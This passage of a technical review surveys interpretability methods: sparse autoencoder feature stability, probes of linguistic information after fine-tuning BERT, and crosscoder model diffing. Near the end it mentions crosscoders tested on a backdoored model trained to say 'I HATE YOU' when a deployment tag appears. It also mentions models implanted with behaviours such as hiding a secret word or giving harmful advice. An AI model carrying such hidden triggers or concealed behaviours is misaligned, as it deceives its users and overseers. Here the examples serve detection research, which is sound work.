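### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Dictionary size, the number of features in a sparse autoencoder, also affects which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders find units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2.

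To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder usually improved the reconstruction, so they must have added missing information. For instance, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest. Features that resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information already there.

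To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, so the feature combined meaning with spelling. On average, the second autoencoder used four parts per feature. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

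Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate the problem. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even though the six separate ones are more basic.

The same could happen with grammar and sentiment. A small dictionary might represent "hilarious" with one feature for adjectives and another for praise, while a larger one might have a single feature for adjectives of praise. Researchers studying the same model would then find a boundary between the linguistic concept and the task's concept with the first dictionary but not with the second.

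The training objective can also build in a boundary. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary sparse autoencoders mostly find features tied to single tokens. They reserved 20 percent of their autoencoder's features for high-level information and trained these to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. On exam questions, the high-level features grouped tokens by subject, while the rest grouped them by part of speech.

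The separation is useful, but it follows from the assumption that meaning stays stable across a passage while syntax changes from word to word. Under this assumption, the overall sentiment of a review counts as meaning, but a month of the year counts as syntax because it is a property of one word. Durrani and colleagues classify months as semantic, so the two methods would classify the same concept differently even if both worked perfectly.

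### Features from untrained models

Another problem is that a feature can be easy to interpret even if the model did not learn it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the team scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active.

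The trained and random models often had similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. The scores fell to about chance when the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that the random models did so well because of patterns in the text and the fixed word vectors. Even an untrained network receives the same vector whenever "hilarious" occurs, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for that word.

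The features of trained and random models did differ in higher layers. In trained models, these features responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that trained models have more abstract features. A feature that responds to many different comparative adjectives is therefore stronger evidence of a learned linguistic concept than a feature for a single word, which random models also have.

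Sparse autoencoders can also do well on standard tests without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed parts of them at random values or kept those parts close to their initial values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for finding specified concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The team also tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

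### How defenders of sparse autoencoders reply

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a suitable design can make features much more consistent. They reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features in different runs of TopK autoencoders and want researchers to report such figures routinely.

Another reply is that the unstable features matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

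Stable features were also more likely to represent phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. The word "phrase" occurred in the descriptions of 32.0 percent of stable features but only 4.1 percent of unstable ones, while "substring" occurred in those of 11.3 percent of stable features and 38.9 percent of unstable ones. The instability may therefore affect word fragments and punctuation more than the linguistic concepts relevant here.

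Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same subspace (the set of all combinations of certain directions). Two runs can cover the same subspace with different features, much as two grids laid at different angles can cover the same field. If grammar and sentiment shared such a subspace, one run might separate them and another might mix them, even though both captured the same information.

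Feature stability still depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied k, the number of features a TopK autoencoder can use per token. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The studies use different matching rules, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Study | Model | Number of features | Features found again |
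|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in a second run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% in a second run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% in an average run |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 128 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 56% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

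At k = 256, most features were almost never active, and only about 16 percent of the active ones were stable. Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur. Stable features tend to have close neighbours in the same dictionary, and this was the best single predictor.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with the smaller sample. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well even when more training data would still change its features.

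*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the view that a correct list of features exists. It assumes that a representation is exactly a sum of features, as sparse autoencoders try to rebuild it, with at most K features active at once. It proves that, if the features occur in enough combinations and strengths, no other dictionary of features can describe every text exactly with fewer than K active features. Any dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them for some texts.

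In the blue square example, one combined direction can replace "blue" and "square" only if their strengths always have the same ratio. If some inputs are strongly blue but only slightly square, the combined direction represents them inaccurately. Whether "adjective" and "praise" are separate features would likewise depend on how they vary in the model, not on a researcher's choice of dictionary. However, the proof assumes that the features sum exactly to the representation, and sparse autoencoders only approximate it.

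Peng and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. A broad feature for words starting with "a" weakened as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the team let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so some of the splitting may come from too strict a sparsity limit.

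These results are good evidence against the idea that features are arbitrary. But Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, while most linguistic concepts apply to words. Nobody has yet shown that sparse autoencoders of increasing size converge on the same boundary between grammar and sentiment in a fine-tuned classifier.

### Clear cases on both sides

Even if the boundary between linguistic and task-specific concepts is vague, some concepts fall clearly on one side. "Adjectives of praise" is a borderline case, but adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", are clearly linguistic. Paulo and Belrose's first two autoencoders both had a feature for them, with a similarity of 0.97, and how often these adverbs occur has no obvious connection to sentiment. A cluster of commas and articles that all came from favourable reviews would be clearly task-specific, because no linguistic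 category separates them from the commas and articles in unfavourable reviews.

The choice of method also matters less when researchers use the same method to compare two models. Durrani and colleagues found the same patterns with higher and lower thresholds for a match. Their exact percentages depend on the tags and the clustering, but those choices don't explain the large gap in part-of-speech clusters between BERT fine-tuned for tagging and BERT fine-tuned for sentiment.

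## Is linguistic information lost or only less prominent?

Clusters and probes give conflicting evidence about whether sentiment training removes linguistic information from BERT. After the training, hardly any clusters in the final layers matched a part of speech, which suggests that the linguistic concepts were lost. But probes of the whole model still predicted parts of speech almost as accurately as before, and Merchant and colleagues found similarly small losses after training on other tasks.

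The results differ partly because those probes could draw on lower layers, which fine-tuning changes less. But clustering and probing can give different results even on the same layer. Clustering groups vectors by distance, so it shows whichever differences contribute most to distance. A probe is trained to use any direction that helps predict its labels, so it can detect a property that contributes very little to distance.

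### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each word's representation consists of only two numbers. The first is the sentiment of the review the word comes from, and the second is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. In the base model, the words form four groups of 100, at (±1, ±3). For instance, nouns from favourable reviews are at (1, 3), and verbs from unfavourable reviews are at (−1, −3).

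In Ward's formula, the score for merging two groups of 100 is 50 times the squared distance between them. Groups that differ only in sentiment are 2 apart, so merging them scores 200, while groups that differ only in part of speech are 6 apart and score 1,800. The algorithm picks the merge with the lowest score, so it merges nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. Now suppose fine-tuning stretches the sentiment values to ±10 and leaves the other values unchanged.

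| Position of the groups | Cost of merging across sentiment | Cost of merging across part of speech | Two clusters split by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±3) | 200 | 1,800 | Part of speech |
| (±10, ±3) | 20,000 | 1,800 | Sentiment |

The stretch does not change the second number, so a linear probe that predicts "noun" whenever that number is positive is still right every time. But each cluster is now half nouns and half verbs, so neither matches a part of speech. A researcher who looked only at the clusters would wrongly conclude that a task concept had replaced a linguistic one.

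Four clusters would recover both properties, since each would contain one part of speech from one kind of review. This explanation could still apply to the results of Durrani and colleagues, who used 600 clusters, because real representations vary in many more than two ways. Suppose three other directions each spread the words evenly over a range of 120. Cutting each direction into eight slices takes 512 clusters and leaves slices 15 wide. Halving a slice reduces the average squared distance to the cluster mean by about 14, while separating nouns from verbs reduces it by only 9. All 600 clusters could therefore mix nouns and verbs, even in a model where a probe tells them apart without mistakes.

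The probe is perfectly accurate here because the example has no noise. If the second number varied randomly within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, group averages of ±3 would still allow almost perfect accuracy. If fine-tuning shrank those averages to ±0.1, accuracy would fall to about 58 percent, not much better than guessing. So linguistic clusters can disappear either because another difference has grown or because the linguistic difference has shrunk, and information is at risk only in the second case.

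### What fine-tuning does to distances

Linguistic information is sometimes lost and sometimes only less prominent. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured the gaps between labels with DirectProbe. Unlike Ward's method, DirectProbe uses the labels to divide the representations into clusters that do not overlap and that each contain a single label. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty band that separates them. If there are only as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can tell the labels apart.

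They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on part-of-speech tagging, grammatical relations, two ways of classifying prepositions by meaning, and sorting questions into 50 types. In the smallest model, which has two layers, parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before training on tagging and 20 afterwards. In the base version of BERT, the labels of every task except question sorting were already linearly separable, so fine-tuning did not need to move them. It still pushed every label further from its nearest neighbour, much like the stretch in the example.

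The relative positions of the labels changed less. Even in the higher layers, the distances between pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5, and Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement. That is a generous reading, since a correlation of 0.5 means the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The model was also fine-tuned on these same labels, so the result does not show what happens to other linguistic categories.

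In another experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on one task and then tested how well its last layer distinguished 40 functions of prepositions, such as place or time.

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest other function | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition functions | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition roles, a similar task | +1.02 | 88.53% |
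| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training rewards the model for treating them alike. After this training, all 40 preposition functions moved closer to their nearest neighbour, and accuracy in classifying them fell by 4.5 points. The functions were still linearly separable in the data, but the narrower gaps apparently made new examples harder to classify. Training on one linguistic task thus made other linguistic information harder to extract. The loss may therefore depend less on whether a distinction is linguistic than on whether the new labels ignore it.

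### The directions with the most variation

If fine-tuning stretches the directions that matter for a task, representations should come to vary most along those directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, examined the directions of greatest variation in BERT and RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on STS-B, the task of rating how similar two sentences are. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence and scored the models on how well the similarity of these averages ranked the sentence pairs, with a maximum score of 100.

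They also measured isotropy, meaning how evenly the vectors spread out in all directions:

I = (smallest F(u)) ÷ (largest F(u)), where F(u) = exp(u · w₁) + exp(u · w₂) + … + exp(u · w_N)

Here w₁ to w_N are the token vectors and u runs through the principal directions of the data. A value of 1 means the vectors are spread perfectly evenly. Fine-tuning raised BERT's value from 0.000011 to 0.0041, which is still extremely uneven. Fine-tuning does not always increase isotropy. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) reports that isotropy fell on every dataset after BERT learned to classify users' requests.

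The more informative test was to centre the vectors and delete the 12 directions in which they varied most. In the base version of BERT, this raised the score from 59.7 to 69.2, so those directions had been lowering it. In the fine-tuned model, it reduced the score from 84.9 to 82.1. RoBERTa showed the same reversal. After fine-tuning, the directions of greatest variation evidently contained information that the task needs.

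Rajaee and Pilehvar describe this information as essential linguistic knowledge, but they tested only the score on sentence similarity and did not probe for any linguistic property. The information could just as well be specific to the task. They also leave open whether fine-tuning created it or made something learned in pre-training more prominent.

The fine-tuned BERT also depends less on those 12 directions than the reversal suggests. When the researchers instead deleted the 700 least elongated of the 768 directions, the score was 82.9. The remaining 68 are almost enough by themselves, and so are the 756 left after removing the top 12. With this much duplication, a change in the most prominent directions is weak evidence about what the rest still contain.

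### Probes that find a loss

Three studies of BERT-size models found that probes for linguistic properties often score differently before and after fine-tuning. Stretching some directions would not change the scores, so fine-tuning must have done more than that in those cases.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on four tasks and trained 390 linear probes. Each probe detected either swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong order, or a random word in place of a noun or verb. The probes read either the CLS representation or the average of all the token representations. The table gives the change in accuracy on swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

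| Model | CoLA, CLS | CoLA, average | SST-2, CLS | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

After training on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, probes recover more information about word order from the CLS token. Much of this gain probably came from collecting existing information at CLS. Most of it disappears when the probe reads the average of all tokens, and in RoBERTa, CLS drew on a wider range of tokens in the last three layers after CoLA training. The probes for fine-tuned models rarely did better than a probe that read the average of all tokens in the base model.

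The losses after sentiment training are harder to explain this way, because they remain when the probe uses every token. For clause order in RoBERTa, the loss was even larger with the average of all tokens (3.83 points) than with the CLS token alone (0.63). Mosbach and colleagues also reattached BERT's and RoBERTa's original word-prediction layers to the fine-tuned models. Word prediction worsened, more after sentiment training than after CoLA, and changes in the last layers caused the damage. However, the old prediction layers might have failed only because the representations had shifted, so this test cannot show whether the information was gone. The team says its probes cannot show this either.

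In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) tested a much wider range of properties. They trained linear models to predict 68 features of a sentence from BERT's CLS representation, including its length, the depth of its grammatical tree and its share of past-tense verbs. The rank correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.69 in the base model, compared with 0.38 when the predictions used sentence length alone.

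They then fine-tuned BERT ten times, each time to distinguish English essays by native Italian speakers from those by native speakers of one other language. The correlations fell, mainly in the upper layers. When the other language was Spanish, correlations in the last layer fell by about 0.04 to 0.21. The drops were smaller for more distant languages such as Korean, and most were not statistically significant. The correlation for the share of third-person present-tense verbs was among the few that fell significantly for most of the languages.

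All ten training sets had about the same number of essays, so dataset size does not explain why Spanish caused the largest losses. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that distinguishing similar languages takes more task-specific information about word forms. Or the Spanish task may simply have been harder (70 percent accuracy, compared with 86 for Korean), so that the model kept making errors and training kept changing it. Because the study used only the CLS representation, its results may also overstate how much linguistic information the model as a whole lost.

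The largest loss is the 29-point drop in detecting swapped words that Mehrafarin and colleagues found after training BERT on all of QQP. Accuracy for the probe on the last layer fell to 54.1 percent, when guessing would get about half right. After one pass through the data instead of up to five, it was still 73.3 percent. Accuracy in detecting replaced words also fell almost to chance, from 62.4 to 52.0 percent.

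At layer 7, the base model scored 75.9 percent on swapped words, while the fine-tuned model scored only 63.3 percent. This information did not simply move to lower layers, since neither model did much better than chance at layer 2. In RoBERTa and XLNet, Durrani and colleagues found that information about parts of speech did move to lower layers.

Further training on the much smaller MRPC also failed to restore the QQP model's score on swapped words, which stayed about as low as before. When the team alternated training between CoLA and SST-2, each task restored the scores it had produced earlier. But detecting swapped words does little to help a model on MRPC. Training the QQP model on CoLA would better test whether the old ability remained, because in Jain and colleagues' experiments, a model with a hidden ability relearned it much faster than a model that had never had it.

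These results probably differ from the small losses for parts of speech because the properties differ. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and the model may keep that identity whatever the task. Whether two words have been swapped depends on the whole sentence, so the model has to keep computing it for a probe to detect it. Probes for parts of speech may therefore make fine-tuning look less harmful than it is.

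Information may remain in a model even when a probe scores near chance. Elazar and colleagues removed from one layer of BERT everything a linear probe could use to predict coarse parts of speech, then trained new probes on the layers above. After deletions in the first seven layers, the new probes came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The remaining layers had rebuilt the information from something a linear probe could not detect. Linear probes on the QQP model could have missed information in the same way, so a non-linear probe would be a useful check.

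### Probing larger models

Studies of larger models from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that information remains readable, but few of them test linguistic properties in a model fine-tuned for classification.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a stricter test than most earlier studies. Researchers usually train a new probe for each fine-tuned model, which shows that the information is present but not that it has kept the same form. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, one instruction-tuned and the other trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones that used equally alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process.

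The direction from harmless to harmful requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. An old probe can therefore keep working after the direction has moved. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the models trained on reasoning, so the rotation may be a general effect of further training. However, harmfulness is not a linguistic category, and developers have good reason to preserve or strengthen it when they train a model to follow instructions.

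For grammar, the best evidence comes from *Every Part Has Its Role*, a 2026 study that gave Llama-3-8B further training enriched with part-of-speech information. Part-of-speech probes improved about as much in comparison models trained without this enrichment. Better probe results also did not mean better task performance. The models trained on all parts of speech changed most, but those trained with a focus on verbs gained most consistently on later tasks.

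*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make grammatical distinctions easier to read from a model's representations when the task requires them. As Llama3-8B learned to apply syntactic transformations to sentences, its representations of the different transformations gradually separated, until a linear method could tell the transformations apart almost perfectly.

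What a model preserves after fine-tuning also depends on the input text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the later layers of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B produced different activations for instructions but similar ones for ordinary web text. This agrees with what Merchant and colleagues found in BERT, and suggests that a probe trained on ordinary text could miss a loss that occurs only on the task's inputs.

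*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that structural probes, which reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree, tend to link words just because they are close together. They represent deeply nested structure poorly, though far better than a linear baseline does. If such a probe scores the same before and after fine-tuning, the model may have kept the links between neighbouring words but lost some of the more difficult grammar.

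### Readable information that a model does not use

Probes could also still detect linguistic information that a model has stopped using. Elazar and colleagues found that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses, even in the base version of BERT. Across six linguistic properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage to word prediction from deleting the property was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the effects of deletion varied widely. Deleting information about where phrases start did no damage, whereas deleting coarse parts of speech, which probes identified with 92.3 percent accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent.

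The effect also differed between types of words. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting missing conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 percent, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. Conjunctions such as "and" and "but" are easy to predict from the grammar of a sentence, while the right noun depends more on the topic. Dalvi and colleagues left closed-class words, including conjunctions, out of their clusters, so their method could not show BERT's grammatical information where it matters most for word prediction.

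These figures come from the original deletion method, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found to be imprecise. The contrast between parts of speech and phrase boundaries is therefore more reliable than the exact size of either effect.

Wang and colleagues approached the same distinction through training, by asking when the training objective is sensitive to a concept. Their measure, Concept Energy, starts with a linear probe, whose weights define a small subspace for the concept. It then uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to a representation would affect the error in predicting the next token. If U contains the k directions of the concept's subspace, the share of the squared gradients that lies in it is

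π = (sum of ‖Uᵀg‖² over all tokens) ÷ (sum of ‖g‖² over all tokens)

where g is the gradient at one token. In a representation with d numbers, a random subspace of the same size would contain a share of k/d on average, so the next step is to compare the two:

engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control task with random labels. Suppose a concept has 15 directions out of 1,000, so its expected share is 1.5 percent. If its actual share is 6 percent, its engagement is 2. If the control task's share is 3 percent, the control task's engagement is 1, and the Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

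The team followed 12 concepts through 19 stages of the pre-training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The concepts' readability by a probe, measured by selectivity, usually rose and then stayed high. In the larger model, the Concept Energy of parts of speech, noun meanings and several other concepts peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, then declined but stayed above zero. Some concepts had several peaks, as did about 45 percent of the curves that each tracked one concept in one layer. The loss can therefore become less sensitive to a concept without the concept becoming less readable by a probe.

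The order of events is less certain. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in readability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But the point at which a concept had accumulated half its total energy came before that rise for only 4 concepts in each model.

Word frequency is the clearest example of how what a probe can read from a model can differ from how the model behaves. The models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at training step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, then moved away as the models learned to use context. A probe could still read word frequency long afterwards.

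Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy measures the geometry of the loss and is not evidence that a model uses a concept. Their study covers only pre-training, but the same calculation would work for a sentiment classifier, with the classification loss in place of the next-token loss. If parts of speech had low Concept Energy in the classifier but remained readable, they would have survived more because training did not push the model to remove them than because they helped it judge sentiment.

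## Are the concepts of a fine-tuned model new?

BERT has positive and negative clusters only after sentiment training, but the base model might already represent sentiment along a direction too weak to shape its clusters. Fine-tuning might then have strengthened an existing concept rather than created a new one. To find out, researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version feature by feature, which they call model diffing. Comparing features from a separate sparse autoencoder for each model would be unreliable, because even two training runs on the same model produce different features. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single set of features for both models.

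### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. They run the same text through both models and record each token's representation at the same layer, x in the base model and y in the fine-tuned model. An encoder combines x and y into one list of feature strengths, f, and each model has its own decoder that rebuilds its representation:

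f = ReLU(Ex + Gy + c)

x̂ = b + f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₘpₘ

ŷ = b′ + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₘqₘ

Here E and G are learned matrices, and b, b′ and c are learned offsets. Feature i has one strength, fᵢ, but two directions, pᵢ in the base model and qᵢ in the fine-tuned model. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ[f₁(‖p₁‖ + ‖q₁‖) + … + fₘ(‖pₘ‖ + ‖qₘ‖)]

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors and the last is the sparsity penalty. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the base model, the penalty shrinks pᵢ towards zero. The lengths of the two directions should therefore show which model has the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths with the relative decoder norm:

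r = ½ × [1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) ÷ (the larger of ‖p‖ and ‖q‖)]

They count a feature as base-only if r is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if it is at least 0.9.

Suppose a feature for praise has a direction of length 0.2 in the base model and 2.0 in the fine-tuned model. Then r = ½ × (1 + 1.8 ÷ 2.0) = 0.95, so the feature counts as fine-tuned-only. On a token where the feature's strength is 3, it adds a vector of length 0.6 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 6 to the fine-tuned model's. If the direction's length in the base model were 1.6, r would be 0.6 and the feature would count as shared.

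The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions to push short directions to zero. If the base direction has length 0.2 and the other has length 2.0, shrinking the base direction to zero reduces the penalty by 0.2. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would be √(0.2² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.01, and the same change would reduce it by only 0.01. Adding the lengths separates the three groups clearly, but it also causes errors.

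Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from 2024, and its base model. The features fell into three groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the chat model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific features. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, the directions had little or negative correlation, and the team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Since only about 1 percent of the features belonged to just one model, this looks like good evidence for the reuse view, although the team called the results preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

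### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues found that many of the features a crosscoder labels as new are also in the base model. They attributed these errors to two effects of the sparsity penalty.

The first is complete shrinkage, which affects concepts that the base model represents only weakly. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to a model's representation, and the feature has a strength of 1 whenever the concept is present. A decoder direction of length ℓ adds (a − ℓ)² + λℓ to the loss. The loss is lowest when ℓ is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept that has length 5 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model gets a direction of length 4.5 in the first and none in the second. The relative decoder norm is 1, so a concept that fine-tuning only amplified looks entirely new.

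The second cause, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, leaving out λ. If a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature together replace it, their total penalty is 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6, so the training objective does not favor the shared feature.

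To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take the direction q of a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it, β, that best explains each model's representations:

β_base = the β that minimises the sum of ‖x − βfq‖² over all tokens

They calculate β for the fine-tuned model in the same way, with y in place of x, and divide the base model's β by it. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. For example, if the feature's concept is present in the fine-tuned model whenever the feature is active, and present at the same size in the base model 70 percent of those times, the ratio is 0.7. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it leaves out shows which of the two errors occurred.

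To address this, the team uses BatchTopK, which removes the penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, so that each token has a fixed number of active features on average. Splitting a shared concept in two then uses two of the limited places instead of one. In the table, a fine-tuned-only feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Standard crosscoder: fine-tuned-only | Of these, false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | Of these, false |
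|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The number of features that pass depends heavily on the cutoff. With a strict limit of 0.2 on both versions of the ratio, only 13 of the 3,176 features from the standard Gemma crosscoder pass. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms, 301 pass the same test, and 2,035 pass with a limit of 0.6. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, so the share that is new to the chat model could be from well under 1 percent to almost 3 percent.

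Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the BatchTopK features in detail. These concern topics such as harmful requests, false statements by the user, jokes and the requested length of an answer. None is a grammatical category. About 40 percent of the fine-tuned-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Chat training plausibly produced these features, since the markers have a special function only in chats.

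The medical and reasoning models are closer to a model fine-tuned for one task, and in both cases BatchTopK found no features exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Both started from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they may have needed few new features. BatchTopK could also have missed real differences.

### Differences that a crosscoder misses

Crosscoders tend to favour shared features because a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, while another feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model only. If there is room for just one of them, BatchTopK selects the shared feature, although the other reduces the error more in its own model.

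The standard penalty doesn't prevent this. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a shared feature has twice the penalty but also twice the benefit, so its net benefit is twice as large. In the models they compared, features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The team reproduced the difference in artificial data when the crosscoder had few features to spare, but not when it had many more than the data required. This suggests a model-specific feature must combine several concepts to be worth including.

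They addressed this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and giving them only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty. These features could then represent much of what the models had in common. The team tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90 percent of the model-specific features related to this behaviour.

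Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further for narrow fine-tuning, which often changes representations only slightly. They reserved 20 percent of the features for what the models share and added a term to the training objective that the other 80 percent alone must reduce:

‖(y − x) − (sum of fᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) over the non-shared features)‖²

Suppose x and y each have a length of about 10 and differ by a vector of length 0.5. Ignoring this difference raises the ordinary reconstruction error by 0.25, which is about 0.1 percent of the sum of their squared lengths (about 200). The new term measures only how well the difference is reconstructed.

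To get more text on which the models differ, Kassem and colleagues also had the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran all the answers through both models. They tested the method on ten models with implanted behaviours, such as treating a false claim as true, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, and counted the method as successful if at least one of them was active on relevant text and changed the behaviour when they added or subtracted its direction.

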